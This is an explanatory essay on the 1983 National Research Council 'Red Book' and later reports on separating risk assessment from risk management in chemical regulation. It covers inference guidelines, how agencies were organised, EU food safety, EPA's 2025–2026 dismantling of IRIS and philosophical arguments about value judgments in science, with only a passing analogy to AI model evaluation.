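# The 1983 "Red Book" on separating risk assessment from risk management, and its use in AI governance

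## What the 1983 report meant by risk assessment and risk management

*Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), commonly called the Red Book, is a National Research Council report on how US agencies should judge the dangers of toxic chemicals. The US National Academy of Sciences advises the government through the Council. The committee that wrote the report asked regulators to distinguish risk assessment, which is describing what harm a hazard may do and how likely that harm is, from risk management, which is choosing what to do about it. The committee advised against putting the two activities in separate organisations, although many people remember the report as calling for that. Regulators have widely adopted the report's definitions. People who work on AI governance now face a version of the same problem when evaluators measure what a model can do and somebody else decides whether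 to release it.

### The disputes behind the report

During the 1970s Congress passed many laws on health hazards in the environment and the workplace, and the agencies applying them soon faced questions that nobody could answer. Toxicologists had previously set limits for poisons by finding the dose at which test animals showed no effect and dividing it by a safety factor. But for carcinogens, nobody could show that any dose above zero was harmless. Meanwhile, laboratories were finding more suspect chemicals and detecting smaller traces of them. The committee cited fewer than 30 agents definitely linked to cancer in humans and some 1,500 reported to cause cancer in animals. Laboratories had tested only about 7,000 of the more than five million known substances.

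Most decisions therefore rested on indirect evidence, and people disputed them. In his covering letter, Frank Press, the Council's chairman, named saccharin, nitrites in food, formaldehyde in home insulation and asbestos among the substances whose regulation critics had questioned. The evidence that asbestos harms people was clear, but the case against saccharin relied on animal tests, which made it easy to mock ("Caution: Saccharin is hazardous to your rat"). Congress passed a special law to keep the sweetener on the market.

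The Supreme Court added to the pressure in 1980, when it struck down a workplace limit for benzene, an industrial chemical. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had set the limit under its policy of cutting carcinogens as far as technology allowed, without first asking whether existing concentrations posed a significant risk. No opinion commanded a majority. Four justices concluded that OSHA could regulate only after finding a significant risk, although, according to the National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), they did not define "significant" or require a precise figure. *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Callahan and Sexton, 2007) describes the ruling as a major push for risk assessment inside the agencies. An agency that must show a significant risk needs some way of estimating how large the risk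 is, and OSHA had until then refused to use such estimates except to set priorities. It revised its cancer policy in 1981 to fit the ruling, then withdrew the revision and reopened the whole policy.

Congress ordered the study in Public Law 96-528 and had the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) arrange it. The FDA signed the contract with the Academy, so later accounts that credit the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) are wrong. The committee had fourteen members, from universities, industry, a trade union and a conservation group among other places, and worked from October 1981 to January 1983. It had three questions to answer:

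- Is there merit in separating the work of assessing risks from the work of making regulatory decisions?
- Could a single organisation do the risk assessments for all the regulatory agencies?
- Could all the agencies use the same guidelines for risk assessment?

The first two questions arose from a suspicion that agencies were adjusting the science to fit decisions they had already made. The committee did not think moving the assessors elsewhere would solve this, and put more hope in common guidelines. It had to define its terms before it could argue either point, because people were using "risk assessment" to mean several different things.

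### Two definitions and four steps

The National Research Council's Red Book defines risk assessment as "the use of the factual base to define the health effects of exposure" to something hazardous. It defines risk management as comparing possible policies and choosing the most suitable one for the case. To make that choice, regulators combine the assessment with engineering data and with social, economic and political concerns. An assessment can be qualitative when the data don't support a number, but assessors must describe its uncertainty. How much risk is acceptable and whether a control is worth its cost are value judgments, which the report treats as part of risk management.

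Each activity still uses the other's results. Assessors first estimate the current risk. If it looks serious enough to act on, regulators draw up options, and the assessors then estimate how much risk would remain under each.

A full assessment has four steps. The first, hazard identification, determines whether a substance can cause a particular harm. Good studies of exposed people are the most convincing evidence, but they are hard to get because the groups are often small, people are exposed to many substances at once, and cancer appears long after the exposure. Assessors therefore rely mostly on animal experiments, with some support from quick laboratory tests, such as those for mutations, and from chemical resemblance to known carcinogens. For some legal purposes, the assessment can stop at this step. In the Delaney clause of 1958, for example, Congress banned food additives that cause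 cancer in animals, however small the risk.

Most of the difficulty arises in dose-response assessment, which estimates how the chance of harm changes with the dose. In a typical animal test of the time, one group received the highest dose it could tolerate, a second received half of that, and a third received none. People are usually exposed to far lower doses, so an assessor has to extend a curve down from one or two data points to doses nobody has tested, and then convert the animal dose into a human one. The largest experiment on record, ED01, used 24,000 mice, but its designers still aimed only to find the dose that raises tumour incidence by 1%. Regulators often care about much smaller risks, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

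Several mathematical models fit the animal data about equally well but give different results at low doses. A 1981 Academy study used three models to calculate the dose of a carcinogenic nitrosamine that would cause cancer in one rat in a million. Two of the models gave 0.03 and 0.04 parts per billion, while the third gave 2.7, ninety times the lowest figure. The method of converting animal doses to human doses could change the calculated risk by a further factor of up to 35.

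Exposure assessment estimates who comes into contact with the substance, how much they take in, how often and for how long. Measurements are usually incomplete, and exposure depends heavily on people's habits. The committee gave the example of a solvent that one person uses outdoors and another uses in a small, badly ventilated room. Risk characterization, the last step, combines the exposure and dose-response estimates into a statement of the expected harm, including the uncertainty from the earlier steps. The committee thought this step involved no new science, though it does require judgment, such as how to group people who differ in sensitivity.

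### Risk assessment policy

At many points in these steps, the assessor has to make a choice that the evidence doesn't settle. For cancer, the committee identified 25 such points in hazard identification and 13 in dose-response assessment. The assessor must decide, for example, whether a positive study should outweigh a negative one of similar quality, whether benign tumours count as much as malignant ones, and whether to base the estimate on the most sensitive species or on all the species tested. In each case several options are scientifically plausible, and they often differ in how cautious they are. Counting benign tumours will often make a substance look more dangerous.

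The 1983 committee called these choices risk assessment policy, and the 1994 National Research Council committee called them "science-policy choices". Readers often miss this category because the Red Book is commonly understood as leaving only facts to assessors and values to managers. An assessor who picks the cautious option because it seems better to overestimate a risk than to underestimate it is making a policy choice within the assessment. The assessor may well regard this as professional judgment, while a regulatory official may see it as a decision about how protective the agency should be. The 1983 committee concluded that nobody could eliminate this mixture of science and policy, although assessors could identify most of the places where policy enters and state their reasons.

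In 1980 the American Industrial Health Council, an industry group, argued that scientists should give their best estimate of the real risk, without any built-in caution, and let regulators consider costs and benefits afterwards. The committee replied that an assessment always includes some policy, so the issues are what the policy is and whether assessors apply it consistently. This reply seems right for cancer risks at low doses, because when several models fit the same data and their results differ by a factor of ninety, it is unclear what an estimate free of policy would be.

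The committee did want to keep risk assessment policy separate from risk management policy. An agency that makes cautious assumptions about every chemical is following a general policy, which outsiders can recognise and dispute. The committee worried more about an agency that picks cautious assumptions for the chemicals it wants to restrict and relaxed ones for those it would rather leave alone. In that case, a consideration such as a product's economic importance, which regulators can properly weigh when choosing what to do, has influenced the estimate of how dangerous the product is. The committee warned that an assessment would lose its credibility if it even appeared to be influenced in this way.

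### Inference guidelines and default options

The committee proposed that agencies make these choices in advance, through inference guidelines. An inference guideline is "an explicit statement of a predetermined choice" among the methods for inferring human risk from inadequate data. For example, it might specify which model to use for low doses. Without guidelines, assessors choose their methods substance by substance, and they may know which answer would be convenient. Applying one published rule to a whole series of chemicals makes it harder to skew the estimate for a single product, and an agency that has not done so can point to the rule as proof. California's health department gave much the same reason when it issued its own guidelines in 1985. People can still argue about whether a method is sensible, but they do so in general terms, when no particular product is at stake.

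The default option is the method a guideline prescribes, which assessors use unless specific evidence justifies another. How much evidence that should take was disputed, as two guidelines on benign tumours show. In 1979 a joint group from EPA, FDA, OSHA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to count benign tumours as evidence of cancer unless there was "definitive evidence" that the substance could not cause malignant ones. The group did not specify what would count as definitive evidence. Under its own 1980 rule, OSHA would not consider an argument that a substance could not cause malignant tumours unless it came with at least two well-conducted lifetime experiments in each of two mammal species, along with tissue slides and a qualified pathologist's diagnosis.

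OSHA had a practical reason to be strict. It had completed only seven rules in nine years, and it blamed this partly on having to argue the same scientific questions again for every chemical. But writing the guidelines took three years and produced a record of more than 250,000 pages, and OSHA had still not applied them when the committee issued its report.

The committee preferred flexible guidelines, common to all the agencies, which experts would review from time to time. It accepted that flexibility reduces predictability somewhat. Flexibility also restores some of the discretion that guidelines remove, since assessors who dislike the default can look for an exception. It is therefore important that, as the committee also proposed, agencies put their assessments in writing and state the basis for each choice among methods. The committee also held that public officials, and not only scientists,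 must be accountable for the policy content of the guidelines.

Callahan and Sexton note that EPA was the only federal regulatory agency to follow the recommendation. It published guidelines for cancer in 1986. Its default for low doses was a curve-fitting procedure that produces nearly a straight line close to zero. Assessors could depart from this default if they had "adequate evidence" that the substance worked differently, such as evidence that it was harmless below some threshold. Anyone who wanted to use another model therefore had to make the case for it, and critics later criticized the defaults themselves.

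### One experiment, two estimates

Suppose that a daily dose of 10 milligrams of some substance per kilogram of body weight (10 mg/kg) causes tumours in an extra 10% of test animals, that 1 mg/kg a day produces no visible increase, and that people receive 0.001 mg/kg a day. Assume also that a given dose per kilogram affects people and animals equally, which is one of the choices an assessor has to make.

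One assessor draws a straight line from the 10 mg/kg result down to zero risk at zero dose. The slope is 0.10 ÷ 10, or 0.01 of extra risk for each mg/kg. At a dose of 0.001 mg/kg, the extra risk is 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.00001, which is 1 extra cancer in every 100,000 people who receive that dose throughout their lives.

A second assessor assumes a threshold, takes 1 mg/kg a day as the no-effect dose and divides it by a safety factor of 100. Two FDA scientists, O.G. Fitzhugh and A. Lehman, proposed this factor in the early 1950s for substances other than carcinogens. They allowed a factor of 10 because the average person may be more sensitive than a laboratory animal, and another 10 because some people are more sensitive than the average. The limit is therefore 0.01 mg/kg a day. People receive a tenth of that, so the second assessor expects no harm.

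The experiment cannot show which model is right. If the straight line is correct, 1 mg/kg should give tumours to an extra 1% of the animals. In a group of 50 that is half an animal on average, with a 60% chance of seeing no extra tumours, so their absence at 1 mg/kg is compatible with both models. At the human dose, the straight line implies one extra tumour in 100,000 animals, and no laboratory will run a test large enough to detect that.

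In 1983, the National Research Council committee considered thresholds biologically plausible but impossible to confirm. It added that even if each individual has a threshold, a single threshold would probably not apply to a whole population. The ED01 data had seemed to show a threshold for bladder tumours, but it disappeared when analysts replotted the data at a higher resolution.

The choice between "1 in 100,000" and "no expected harm" is therefore risk assessment policy. Under a guideline like EPA's, both assessors would have to report 1 in 100,000 unless they had good evidence of a threshold for this substance. The same rule would apply to a popular sweetener and to an easily replaced solvent.

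Whether a risk of 1 in 100,000 is too high is a question for risk management. The National Research Council committee of 1994 describes how EPA answered this kind of question for hazardous air pollutants. The Clean Air Act required EPA to protect public health with an "ample margin of safety". In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency must first decide what degree of risk is acceptable, and only then consider technological feasibility in setting the margin. EPA responded that it would presume a lifetime extra cancer risk of about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person to be acceptable, and would aim to bring as many people as possible to a risk no higher than 1 in a million. It would also consider the expected number of cases, the distribution of the risk and the uncertainties.

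If the invented substance were an air pollutant and the most exposed person received a dose of 0.001 mg/kg, the estimated risk would fall between the benchmarks, ten times below the first and ten times above the second. Assessors could also estimate how many people live near the source and how much a filter would lower their exposure. They could not determine from those facts whether the reduction is worth the price of the filter, and they could not derive the figure of 1 in 10,000 from toxicology. If the threshold model had been the default, however, assessors would have expected no harm, and EPA's managers would have had no risk to weigh against the price of the filter.

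## Whether assessors and decision-makers should work in separate organisations

Two of the three questions Congress gave the committee were about who should assess risks, and detailed proposals already existed to take that work away from the regulators. Representative William Wampler's bill, H.R. 638, would have created a National Science Council of 15 full-time scientists. Any party to a formal dispute with an agency could have referred a scientific question to the council, which would have had 90 days to give an answer that bound the agency. The American Industrial Health Council proposed a panel of 15 part-time scientists under the National Academy of Sciences. The panel's findings would not have been binding, but agencies would have had to presume them valid unless someone rebutted them.

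### Four models and their record

The committee compared these ideas with what agencies had done, mostly in the 1970s. Its case studies are in the National Academies' *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment*, the third chapter of the Red Book, which describes four models:

- Integration: one unit assesses the risk and drafts the regulation. This was the most common arrangement, and the committee's examples were OSHA's health standards directorate and the FDA's Bureau of Foods.
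- Separation within an agency: an assessment group works apart from the regulatory offices but belongs to the same agency, as EPA's Carcinogen Assessment Group did.
- Separation outside the agency: another institution or an outside panel does the assessment. The main example was the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which advised OSHA.
- Scientific review panels: agency staff write the assessment and independent scientists criticise it.

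The clearest case of a decision coming before the science arose in a unit where assessors and decision-makers worked together. In 1979 the FDA announced that it was contemplating action against nitrite, a preservative used in cured meat, before scientists in its Bureau of Foods had had a chance to evaluate the critical toxicity data or refer them to an independent panel. The bureau also gave outsiders little to check, because its Cancer Assessment Committee did not usually write formal assessments. The committee's twelve members, all FDA employees, made the final decisions on whether substances caused cancer.

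OSHA had a similar weakness. It first made its view of a risk public in the preamble to a proposed standard, and relied on the hearings to correct mistakes. The committee did not consider this an adequate substitute for independent review. OSHA had tried to have one office assess carcinogens and another draft the standards, but it had so few staff that the same people did both.

EPA's Carcinogen Assessment Group shows what separation within an agency could achieve. The EPA Administrator created it in 1976 and placed it in the research office, which protected its staff from the daily pressures on the offices that wrote regulations. In October 1982 it had 11 professionals, nine of them with doctorates, and only one person had ever left. By then it had assessed about 150 chemicals, always at the request of a regulatory office. But the Office of Toxic Substances, which might have been expected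 to use the group heavily, did its own assessments, apparently partly because the group took too long.

The group's independence did not make its policy choices easier to see. It had changed its guidelines several times without publishing the current version in a single document, and it did not state in its assessments which guidelines it had applied. A subcommittee of EPA's Science Advisory Board reviewed six of the assessments in 1980 and objected to, among other things, their reliance on liver tumours in mice and on a single model for low doses. The subcommittee regarded these as scientific questions, while EPA's staff thought the agency had settled them by choosing cautious policies. An outsider could not have told from the assessments who was right, because they did not separate scientific reasoning from policy reasoning.

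NIOSH was much more separate from the regulator, OSHA. The 1970 law that created both agencies put OSHA in the Department of Labor and NIOSH in what became the Department of Health and Human Services. NIOSH wrote "criteria documents" that reviewed a hazard and recommended a standard. By May 1982 it had sent OSHA documents on about 100 subjects. In ten years OSHA issued permanent health standards for 23 substances or processes, 14 of them in a single rule. Before 1976 NIOSH staff chose topics with little input from OSHA, so the documents often dealt with hazards OSHA was not planning to regulate. OSHA later hired its own health scientists, partly because a court had told it to review for itself all the studies behind a proposed standard. The two agencies then duplicated some of each other's work.

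The committee blamed the mismatch on the difficulty of coordinating two bodies in different places and departments. That is plausible, but OSHA made rules so slowly that it could not have used 100 documents under any arrangement. The case is also a poor test of whether separation keeps politics out of an assessment. NIOSH did some risk management itself, since it recommended standards and considered engineering controls, and it had no written guidelines for checking its judgments. The committee found it difficult to determine whether the separation had kept such considerations out of NIOSH's assessments.

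A panel on formaldehyde gave better results. In April 1980 the Consumer Product Safety Commission asked the National Toxicology Program, which coordinates federal toxicity testing, to help set up a joint panel. Sixteen government scientists, some from the EPA, the FDA and OSHA, met three times and reported within six or seven months. They concluded that formaldehyde causes cancer in animals that inhale it, and that no study of exposed people ruled out a risk to humans. Other scientists widely accepted these conclusions.

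The Commission then banned urea-formaldehyde foam insulation in early 1982, while EPA and OSHA declined to act and the FDA considered the exposures from its products too small to matter. The committee did not count these differences against the panel. The agencies dealt with different exposures under different laws, and the 1980 election had changed regulatory policy at EPA and OSHA. If assessment and management are distinct, agencies can agree about a hazard and still reasonably disagree about what to do. It is hard to tell whether these agencies agreed about the hazard, since OSHA also relied on its own assessment and EPA did not clearly document how far it had used the panel's.

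Permanent review panels had the best record. EPA's Scientific Advisory Panel on pesticides had seven members, whom the Administrator chose from 12 nominees put forward by the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. It usually met every month, in public. The panel endorsed most of the assessments it saw, although some critics of EPA had expected it to reject the agency's science. Its endorsements made EPA's decisions harder to attack in court. The panel's advice also went beyond science. Congress had asked it to review proposed regulations as well as the studies behind them, and it routinely commented on which option EPA should choose.

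Explaining their reasoning in public also seems to have helped the outside panels that reviewed non-prescription drugs for the FDA. Seventeen panels met 522 times over nine years and examined 722 active ingredients. Manufacturers gave up most of the ingredients whose effectiveness the panels doubted. The committee credited this to open meetings and thorough documentation, but noted that few major products had been at risk and that the slow pace gave companies time to change their formulas.

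### The verdict of 1983

The National Research Council committee found "no clear advantage of one administrative structure over another", but it judged that moving risk assessment to an organisation separate from the regulatory agencies was "not appropriate". It recommended that agencies "establish and maintain a clear conceptual distinction" between assessing risks and considering what to do about them. It thought that whether to create a separate assessment office inside an agency should depend on the benefits and drawbacks in each case.

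The committee acknowledged that its evidence was thin. It had few data and no accepted criteria for comparing agencies, so it relied heavily on its members' own experience. It also decided not to look at other countries, because their political institutions were too different. Its finding of "no clear advantage" rests on a handful of dissimilar cases, so structure may still make a difference.

The case against a separate institution rested more on argument. Assessors need to know which options the regulators are considering, and regulators need to ask how good the evidence is and which assumptions affect the result most. A separate body may work on the wrong substances or report too late, as the NIOSH case suggested. The agency would also have to keep its own scientists to understand the assessments it received. Finally, assessment would still involve policy choices. The new institution would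 make them instead of the agency, and somebody would have to hold it politically accountable for them.

Supporters of separation could reply that the committee gave too little weight to pressure that leaves no trace. An assessor whose superior wants a particular answer may choose a convenient method without anyone ordering it, and a survey of organisation charts is unlikely to detect this. The committee accepted that separation might help here. Its answer was to make such choices visible, through measures that agencies could adopt without reorganising:

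- Before deciding whether to regulate, an agency should publish a written assessment that gives its reasons for choosing among methods and distinguishes the scientific basis of its conclusions from the policy basis.
- An independent panel should review the assessment before the agency announces what it intends to do. The panel's criticism would be public but not binding, and decisions not to regulate would need review too.
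- When two or more agencies expect to regulate the same hazard soon, their scientists should assess it jointly, as they did for formaldehyde.
- All the agencies should use the same inference guidelines.
- Congress should establish a Board on Risk Assessment Methods to draft and revise those guidelines, study how agencies use them and identify research needs.

The timing of the review matters most in a case like nitrite. The committee observed that agencies are less receptive to criticism once they have announced a course of action. A separate institute would not have prevented the FDA's early announcement unless a rule had also required the FDA to wait for the institute's findings, and such a rule works just as well when the assessors work inside the agency. But the agency has to follow the rule, and in the nitrite case FDA officials bypassed normal procedures that already provided for review.

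### Europe's separate assessor

For food safety, the European Union put assessors and decision-makers in separate organisations, an arrangement the committee had rejected. During the crisis over BSE, or "mad cow disease", people lost confidence in official assurances that food was safe, and policymakers wanted to protect scientific advice from political and economic interests. A 2002 regulation, the General Food Law, made the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) responsible for assessment at EU level. The European Commission and the member states' authorities decide what to do. Within individual countries, the division of responsibilities varies.

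The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards under two United Nations agencies, asks for a "functional separation" of assessment from management. Different people do the two jobs, though not necessarily in different institutions, and the Commission expects them to keep exchanging information. Under its rules, managers also set risk assessment policy before an assessment begins, in consultation with the assessors. This addresses part of the 1983 committee's objection about accountability, because officials who answer to the public decide how cautious the methods should be and scientists apply them. This approach works less well when an assessor faces a choice that nobody foresaw.

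Few studies have examined how assessors and managers work together under such rules. Menning, Dendler and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Interactions Within EU Food and Feed Risk Analysis*, surveyed 95 professionals from at least 23 countries, of whom 55 worked only in assessment, 31 only in management and nine in both. The researchers asked about ten aspects of the working relationship in each respondent's most recent case and sorted the answers into three types. Cooperation meant occasional contact between bodies that otherwise worked alone, coordination meant formal procedures or a go-between, and collaboration meant joint work.

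Cooperation accounted for 57% of the overall score, collaboration for 26% and coordination for 17%. The two groups described the relationship differently:

| | Assessors | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 65% | 42% |
| Coordination | 15% | 22% |
| Collaboration | 20% | 36% |
| Said the assessment was fully autonomous | 72% | 24% |

Menning and colleagues interpret this as a difference in perception, and suggest that assessors may be describing the independence that society expects of them. In further data from the same project, 35% of the assessors who did not communicate often with managers said one reason was to protect the assessment's independence. But the survey did not match assessors with managers who had worked on the same case. A larger share of managers than assessors described a rapid assessment (38% against 22%), and rapid assessments involved more collaboration than routine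 ones. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences in the kind of assessment each group described.

Survey respondents also rated how effective and efficient the last risk analysis had been. Those who communicated "openly and frequently" were more likely to give the highest ratings than those who exchanged information through formal procedures. This fits the 1983 committee's view that assessors and managers need to talk, but it is weak evidence. It was the only significant result in a model with 20 predictors and 86 respondents, and one such result could easily occur by chance. More collaboration overall was not associated with higher ratings, and groups of respondents with different working styles did not differ significantly in perceived quality.

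Respondents rated their own work, and people who get on well with their colleagues may rate it generously whether or not the science is sound. The data come from July to October 2022, and the response rate can't be calculated because agencies forwarded the invitation to an unknown number of staff. The survey also can't show whether separation is a good idea, because respondents who had done both jobs in their last case weren't asked about interaction, which left no integrated group to compare with the others. Menning and colleagues recommend keeping the separation, with light contact as the norm and closer work for emergencies and unusual risks, as long as agencies record why the closer work was needed.

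### EPA's separation and its reversal

EPA kept risk assessment and risk management in one agency but gave part of the assessment to a separate office. In 1985 it created the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), a database of the health hazards of chemicals and the doses at which they occur. According to EPA's *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (2026), the original aim was to make toxicity evaluations more consistent across the agency. IRIS scientists handled the first two steps of an assessment, hazard identification and dose-response assessment, while the offices that wrote the regulations typically did most of the last two, exposure assessment and risk characterization.

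EPA housed IRIS in its Office of Research and Development. *EPA Leadership Strip the Agency of Its Ability to Protect Us*, by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, quotes EPA's website as calling this placement "intentional" because it let the programme work independently of the offices that used its results. This was the Carcinogen Assessment Group's model on a larger scale, and it drew the same complaint about delay. *Adios, IRIS*, by the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group on the other side of the dispute, describes the programme as a "slow-moving choke point".

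The agency has since dismantled this arrangement. In July 2025 it announced that it would eliminate the research office (PBS News, *EPA eliminates research and development office as it begins thousands of layoffs*, 2025), and it formally began the reorganisation on 22 September. It moved research scientists to other offices, including those that write regulations, and transferred some functions to a new Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions within the Office of the Administrator. EPA said this would align research with its legal duties and put science "at the forefront of the agency's rulemakings".

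The change reached IRIS itself on 27 April 2026, when Deputy Administrator David Fotouhi sent staff a memorandum on risk assessments. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Directed a Shift Away from Using IRIS Values* (2026), he directed the regulatory offices to take a more active part in assessment and to review past decisions based on IRIS values. The memo cited complaints that those values were too conservative and exaggerated the risks. ProPublica reported that the regulatory offices would now do the toxicity assessments and that the IRIS programme was over. In the Red Book's terms, EPA has moved from separating assessment and management within the agency to integrating them.

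The 1983 committee endorsed no particular structure, so it would not have objected to integration itself, but its advice bears on the reasons for the change. An agency that thinks its methods are too cautious can openly revise its guidelines for every chemical. Giving the work to several regulatory offices doesn't settle how cautious the methods should be, and makes it easier for the offices to choose different methods. Supporters and opponents of the change both see this danger. In the Environmental Protection Network's *Former EPA Officials Warn EPA Directive Will Leave Communities Less Protected*, former officials warn of inconsistent methods for the same chemical and of offices without the expertise to replace IRIS. The American Council on Science and Health welcomes the end of the programme but also expects inconsistent values unless EPA finds a credible way to coordinate the offices.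 It notes that the agency's latest cancer guidelines date from 2005.

It is too early to know whether the assessments themselves will change. In June, Graham (2026) reported an official's statement that the administration's priorities influence the agency's research (*EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*). An administration may legitimately decide which subjects its scientists study, and influence over topics is not evidence that anyone has altered an estimate of risk. The reorganisation does show that the old separation had little protection. Congress never authorised IRIS by statute, so EPA's leaders could reassign its work through an internal memorandum. The EU would have to amend its General Food Law to take assessment away from EFSA.

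## Value judgments inside risk assessment, and the reports of 1994 and 1996

In 2026 EPA's deputy administrator cited complaints that IRIS values were too conservative. A conservative estimate is more likely to overstate a risk than to understate it. Such complaints are decades old. In 1994 the National Research Council committee that wrote *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* split over whether EPA should prefer conservative methods when it chooses its default options.

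The members agreed to keep the conceptual distinction between assessment and management, and the view that physically separating the two was inadvisable. They supplemented the Red Book's four steps with a "less linear and more interactive" approach, organised around problems that recur at every step, such as uncertainty and differences between people. They accepted that assessors need defaults when evidence is missing, but could not agree on a principle for choosing them.

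### Caution as a reason for choosing a default

Finkel (1994) wrote *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* on behalf of the members who wanted every default to be scientifically plausible and to tend to protect health where the science is uncertain. A second appendix argued instead for making the maximum use of scientific information.

Finkel argued that a researcher who is unsure can reserve judgment, but a regulator who does so has in effect decided that the present exposure is acceptable. If the regulator's estimate of the risk is too high, society spends more than it would have chosen to, and if it is too low, more people fall ill than society would have tolerated. Finkel thought that the public minds the second error more, and cited legislation and the habits of engineers and doctors as evidence. He added that conservatism in this sense does not determine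 how much money a life is worth, because society can set that figure at any level and still prefer one kind of error to the other.

An industry coalition had compared EPA's estimates to inflated predictions of how long a taxi takes to reach Dulles Airport, outside Washington. Finkel replied that a traveller would want an inflated prediction, because arriving ten minutes late is much worse than arriving ten minutes early. This is sensible advice, but it leaves open whether the driver or the traveller should add the margin. If the driver adds 20 minutes without telling her and she then adds another 20, she will wait at the airport longer than she intended.

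According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the federal government's 1990 Regulatory Program objected to EPA's methods because a margin of safety is a value judgment. The Program argued that the officials who manage risks should make that judgment, and that assessors should not conceal it in an apparently scientific estimate. It also warned that cautious assumptions might overstate the expected risk by several orders of magnitude and draw money towards trivial dangers.

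Caution can build up without anyone intending it. Suppose an assessor multiplies three independent and equally uncertain factors, and for each one picks a value with a 5% chance of being too low. If the uncertainties follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the product has about a 0.2% chance of being too low. Finkel opposed errors of this kind too, which he called misestimation, as when an estimate meant to exceed 95% of the possible values actually exceeds 99.9%. But he saw little evidence that EPA's estimates were markedly above the 95th or 99th percentile, the levels statisticians conventionally use.

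The usual alternative to a cautious estimate is a "best estimate", which is less neutral than it sounds. Finkel argued that even a decision-maker who minds both errors equally needs the average of the possible risks. For the invented substance in the first section, the straight-line model gave a risk of 1 in 100,000 and the threshold model gave none. If scientists think the threshold model is 90% likely to be right, the most probable risk is zero, but the average is a tenth of 1 in 100,000, or 1 in a million. An assessor who reports zero as the best estimate ignores the straight-line model, even though it is plausible.

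Finkel's argument seems stronger here, although it supports reporting the average more than reporting a figure above the average. His opponents are right that a manager who receives only one cautious figure can't tell how cautious it is. Giving the manager both results, with the 90% and the 10%, would address both concerns if someone can defend those percentages. Better evidence would also make the dispute matter less. Finkel's example was the speed of light, for which an extremely cautious upper estimate might exceed the best estimate by only one mile per second.

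### The argument from the cost of error

Philosophers had already argued over whether scientists can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand far stronger evidence to accept that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of some ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

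Let *p* be the probability that a substance causes cancer, *M* the harm from treating a carcinogen as safe, and *F* the harm from treating a safe substance as a carcinogen. Treating the substance as a carcinogen has the lower expected harm when *p* is greater than *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). This threshold is 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad, and 0.1 if missing a carcinogen is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Two scientists who agree on the evidence and both put the probability at 0.3 can therefore disagree about whether to call the substance a carcinogen, because they weigh the two errors differently.

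Richard Jeffrey argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people act on that probability. He observed that one hypothesis bears on many decisions, each with its own costs. How sure we need to be that a vaccine contains no live virus depends on whether we mean to give it to children or to animals, so a scientist who simply "accepts" that it is safe can't serve both purposes. This argument is close to a philosophical defence of the Red Book's conceptual distinction between risk assessment and risk management. It also suits cases like formaldehyde, where several agencies needed the same science for different decisions.

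Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that settling on a probability of 0.3 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3. A follower of Jeffrey can answer that people hold degrees of belief without accepting any further claim about them. That may be true of a single careful reasoner, but an agency has to publish a figure, and someone has to decide when the work behind it is good enough. The consequences of error can reasonably affect that decision, for instance by justifying another year of tests.

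In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas applied the argument to an earlier stage of research. One of her examples was a 1978 study in which Dow Chemical's researchers fed rats dioxin, a toxic by-product of burning and of some industrial processes. Pathologists re-examined the slides of the rats' livers for EPA in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990. The pathologists disagreed on the number of tumours, and those in 1990 found fewer cancers. Douglas argued that a pathologist with a borderline slide must choose which error to risk, as a regulator does. Calling the growth malignant may lead to needless regulation, and calling it benign may leave people exposed. The pathologist makes this choice before anyone calculates a probability, so Jeffrey's division of labour cannot keep it out of the science.

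The different counts don't prove that values swayed the pathologists, because the 1990 readers used newer criteria for classifying liver tumours in rats and some of the change may reflect better pathology. Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, separate disputes over what the evidence means from disputes over how much risk is acceptable. They give the weedkiller glyphosate as an example of the first kind, since expert bodies have disagreed about whether it causes cancer. Douglas's argument requires only that the evidence leave some slides undecided and that somebody decide them, so it does not depend on bias.

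Pathologists can make such choices visible by counting the borderline slides separately. If 10 of 50 rats have clear tumours and another six have doubtful ones, they can report a rate of between 20% and 32%. This becomes impractical when there are many choices. Just two options at each of the 38 points that the 1983 committee listed would allow about 275 billion possible assessments. Most of the choices would barely affect the result, and assessors can test which ones do, but deciding what to test also takes judgment. For the remaining choices, an inference guideline is a reasonable compromise. Officials can choose the rule for doubtful tumours in public and pathologists can then apply it, although they would still have to judge which growths are doubtful.

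### Answering the wrong question

Elliott (2019), in *Managing value-laden judgements in regulatory science and risk assessment*, finds value judgments earlier still, in the choice of what to study and which questions to ask. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996) was mainly concerned with these choices. The Red Book had treated risk characterization as the last step of an assessment, a summary of results that assessors already had. The 1996 report said that even an accurate summary would fail if it dealt with a question that didn't matter to the decision, and that an informed decision "also requires getting the right science".

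The 1996 report used dioxin as an example. In 1994 EPA finished a reassessment of dioxin that had cost $6 million and drew on perhaps a billion dollars' worth of research. The agency condensed a 2,000-page document into a 96-page risk characterization, and scientists still disagreed about the risk of cancer at low doses. The committee asked how much agreement would have helped. Officials needed the assessment for decisions such as where to put waste incinerators and how to clean up contaminated land. In those places dioxin was one chemical among many, and residents also worried about other illnesses, the value of their homes and the fairness of putting another polluting site in a district that already had several.

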